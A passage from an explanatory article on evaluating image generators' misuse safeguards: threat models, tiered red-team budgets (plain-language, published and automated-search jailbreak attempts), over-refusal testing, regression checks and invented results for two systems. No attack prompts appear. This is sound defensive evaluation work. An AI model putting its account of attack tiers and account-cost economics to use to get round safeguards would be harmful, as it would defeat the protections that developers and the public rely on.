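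AISI recommends naming the attackers and assumptions at the start, which would prevent a company from testing only against casual users and then claiming protection against everyone. It also distinguishes three kinds of safeguard: those within the system, such as filters, those that keep attackers out, and those that keep the defences effective over time. OpenAI's table covers only the filters. Account closures and patches could make the whole service considerably safer or, if they work badly, leave it about as safe as the table indicates.

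The five steps don't include a way to weigh one attacker against another. A later paper by Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, *An example safety case for safeguards against misuse*, comes closer to providing one. A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In this example, a hypothetical developer measures how much effort attackers need to get past the safeguards, then uses the result to model how much real misuse the safeguards prevent. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* explains that the developer can set thresholds for acceptable risk and watch for changes after release, for example by paying people who report new jailbreaks.

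This is essentially the expected-harm rule with an added stage for attackers becoming discouraged, and it depends on the same uncertain estimates of who is attacking. In the example, which concerns an AI assistant, slowing down a long project can prevent harm. With an image generator, a single success may be enough to cause the harm, so the delay before the first success matters more than the average pace.

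### A procedure for testing

The evaluator should first define what counts as success. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a threat model as (*s*, *D*, *C*), where *s* is the success rule, *D* is the range of harmful goals from which testers draw their prompts, and *C* covers the attacker's resources, information and constraints. Success rates for two systems are comparable only if all three match. Wan and colleagues say researchers should also report how they chose and validated their judge.

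The budgets below are suggestions for one system. A try means one request for one image.

| Tier | Tester | Budget | When to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct requests | A script with a fixed list | 1,000 tries | At the end of the list |
| Plain-language attacks | 40 people without special training | 50 tries each | After 50 tries, even if some succeed |
| Published attacks | One person with public prompts and code | 2,000 tries | At the end of the budget |
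| Automated search | Specialists with a current program | 4,000 tries | At the end of the budget |
| Severe content | Specialists, within the law | 3,000 tries | At the first confirmed success |

Direct requests are the control. For an open-weight model, the evaluator should add optimisation attacks that use full access to the model, because outsiders will have that access too.

Most tiers need a fixed number of attempts because stopping at the first success inflates the estimated success rate. If an attack works 10% of the time, and testers always stop at the first success and estimate the rate as one divided by the number of attempts, their estimates will average about 26%. For severe content, testers can stop after one confirmed success because that is enough to fail the system.

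The specialists should measure the filters using accounts that the company has agreed not to close. A separate test on ordinary accounts, also with the company's agreement, should then record how many refusals lead the company to close an account. If the two tests were combined, the specialists could not tell whether an attack failed because of the filter or because the account was closed.

A system that refuses everything has a perfect safety score, so the evaluator also needs to test harmless requests. Some should be everyday prompts, and others should come close to what the rules prohibit, such as medical drawings, classical nudes and war photography. False alarms add up because most users are harmless. If one request in 1,000 is hostile, a filter that blocks 99% of hostile requests and 1% of harmless ones will block about ten harmless requests for every hostile one.

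GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* recommends reporting safeguards' false alarms as well as the protection they provide, and giving separate results for each major way of using a model. The same advice suits image generators, because OpenAI's standard mode, thinking mode and less restrictive API setting could all give different results.

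After any change to the model or filters, the evaluator should repeat the original prompts and run a new search. Overall scores can hide improvements in some areas and declines in others. In Timm and colleagues' expert-guided tests, Grok 4.5 eliminated all ten biology jailbreaks found on Grok 4.3 but had as many or more in every other field. Outside reports can reveal problems between tests. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre support public programmes for reporting ways around safeguards, but warn that sorting the reports can take a lot of work.

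The next table shows invented results for systems A and B. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals that treat every try as independent, so intervals from real tests would be wider.

| Test | Tries | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct requests that succeeded | 1,000 | 0.5% (0.2–1.2%) | 0.1% (0.0–0.6%) |
| Plain-language attacks that succeeded | 2,000 | 2.0% (1.5–2.7%) | 0.2% (0.1–0.5%) |
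| Published attacks that succeeded | 2,000 | 3.0% (2.3–3.8%) | 1.0% (0.6–1.5%) |
| Automated search tries that succeeded | 4,000 | 10% (9–11%) | 25% (24–26%) |
| Severe content, excluding child abuse imagery | 3,000 | No successes | No successes |
| Child abuse imagery | – | Not tested directly | Not tested directly |
| Everyday harmless requests refused | 2,000 | 1.0% (0.6–1.5%) | 3.0% (2.3–3.8%) |
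| Borderline harmless requests refused | 500 | 8% (6–11%) | 22% (19–26%) |
| Refusals before an ordinary account closed | Up to 500 | No closure | 60 |

The whole set comes to about 15,000 images per system, which would cost around $800 to generate at GPT-Image-2's medium-quality price. Having people check the images would cost more, since one person spending ten seconds on each would need about 42 hours.

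B's filters stop more plain-language attacks than A's, but they also refuse nearly three times as many borderline harmless requests. The price of accounts makes B's poor result against automated search less alarming. If every failed try were a refusal, 3,000 of them would use up 50 accounts. At $10 an account, that adds $500 to the attacker's costs, enough to put off a hobbyist but probably not an organised group. B's developers should therefore work first on defences against automated search, and A's on defences against plain-language attacks.
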